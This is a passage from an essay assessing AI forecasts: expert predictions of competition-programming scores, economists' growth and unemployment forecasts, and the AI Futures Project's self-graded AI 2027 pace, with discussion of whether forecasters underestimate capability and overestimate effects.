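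If a model scores similarly on the 2026 problems, the experts will have predicted less than half the true figure. The 2026 score could still differ, because one set of problems may be easier than another and a model's training data may have included older problems or their solutions. Even a clear error would show only that the experts misjudged competition programming, where answers are unusually easy to check.

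In February 2026 the panel's economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20 per cent, against 10 per cent among those in the survey, according to Karger and colleagues. The difference may come from the panel's later date or from the choice of people. The two groups' growth forecasts were almost the same. This is consistent with the gap in probabilities, because if rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, raising its probability by ten points adds only a tenth of a point to the overall forecast.

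*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. When the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, it found that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later revised this to "more like 75%". At 65 per cent, a development that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about 37 months, and at 75 per cent, 32 months. The error is substantial for anyone planning around particular dates, but modest for a forecast that many readers considered absurdly fast.

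The grade also calls for some caution, because the forecasters graded their own predictions. A single figure for pace averages predictions that came true early with others that are late, so it depends on which predictions the graders include and how they weight them.

The two records are compatible because 65 or 75 per cent of the very fast pace the AI Futures Project expected may still be faster than most experts thought likely. Typical experts can therefore underestimate AI progress while the AI Futures Project overestimates it.

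### Is there a pattern?

It may be too simple to conclude that forecasters underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate what it will change. Hinton's prediction about radiologists fits the second half of that pattern, as do Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions, which were much better on the technology than on its social effects. But a forecaster who relied on the pattern would raise every forecast of AI's capabilities and lower every forecast of its effects.

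There are already exceptions to both halves of this simple rule. *AI 2027* overestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, but predicted that the Pentagon would sign contracts with AI companies later than it did. American firms predicted their own adoption of AI roughly correctly. These cases cast doubt on the rule, but they are too few to establish a different one.

Counting resolved forecasts also exaggerates the amount of evidence, because many can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose experts predict scores on twenty tests, and all twenty turn out higher than expected because one company found a better way to train its models. That is closer to one surprise than to twenty separate errors. The surprise might not recur in the next five years, and a sudden plateau could make the same experts too optimistic on all twenty tests.

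Any bias is also hard to measure because test results come quickly, whereas effects on jobs and growth may take decades. In the early years, capability will therefore tend to look ahead of schedule and effects behind it. The electric motor would have given the same impression in 1919. To measure a bias properly, researchers need forecasts of both capability and effects from the same people, and enough time for both to be checked.

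Economic growth will be a poor test of these forecasts even in 2030. The economists' typical range for average growth from 2025 to 2029 was 1.0 to 4.0 per cent overall and 1.2 to 5.5 per cent in the rapid scenario, so growth of 2.5 per cent would fit both. Nobody can score the forecasts for the rapid scenario unless it happens, which the economists thought unlikely.

Unemployment may show sooner which view is right. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that AI could push American unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. The economists in the survey expected 5 per cent in 2030, or 6 per cent in the rapid scenario, in which they typically saw only a one-in-ten chance of about 10 per cent or more. Unemployment of 15 per cent would be strong evidence against their view of how the economy absorbs AI, unless a recession or some other shock had caused it.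 If the rate were 5 per cent, that would count against Amodei's warning, though he could reply that he had described a possibility and that the effect was still to come.
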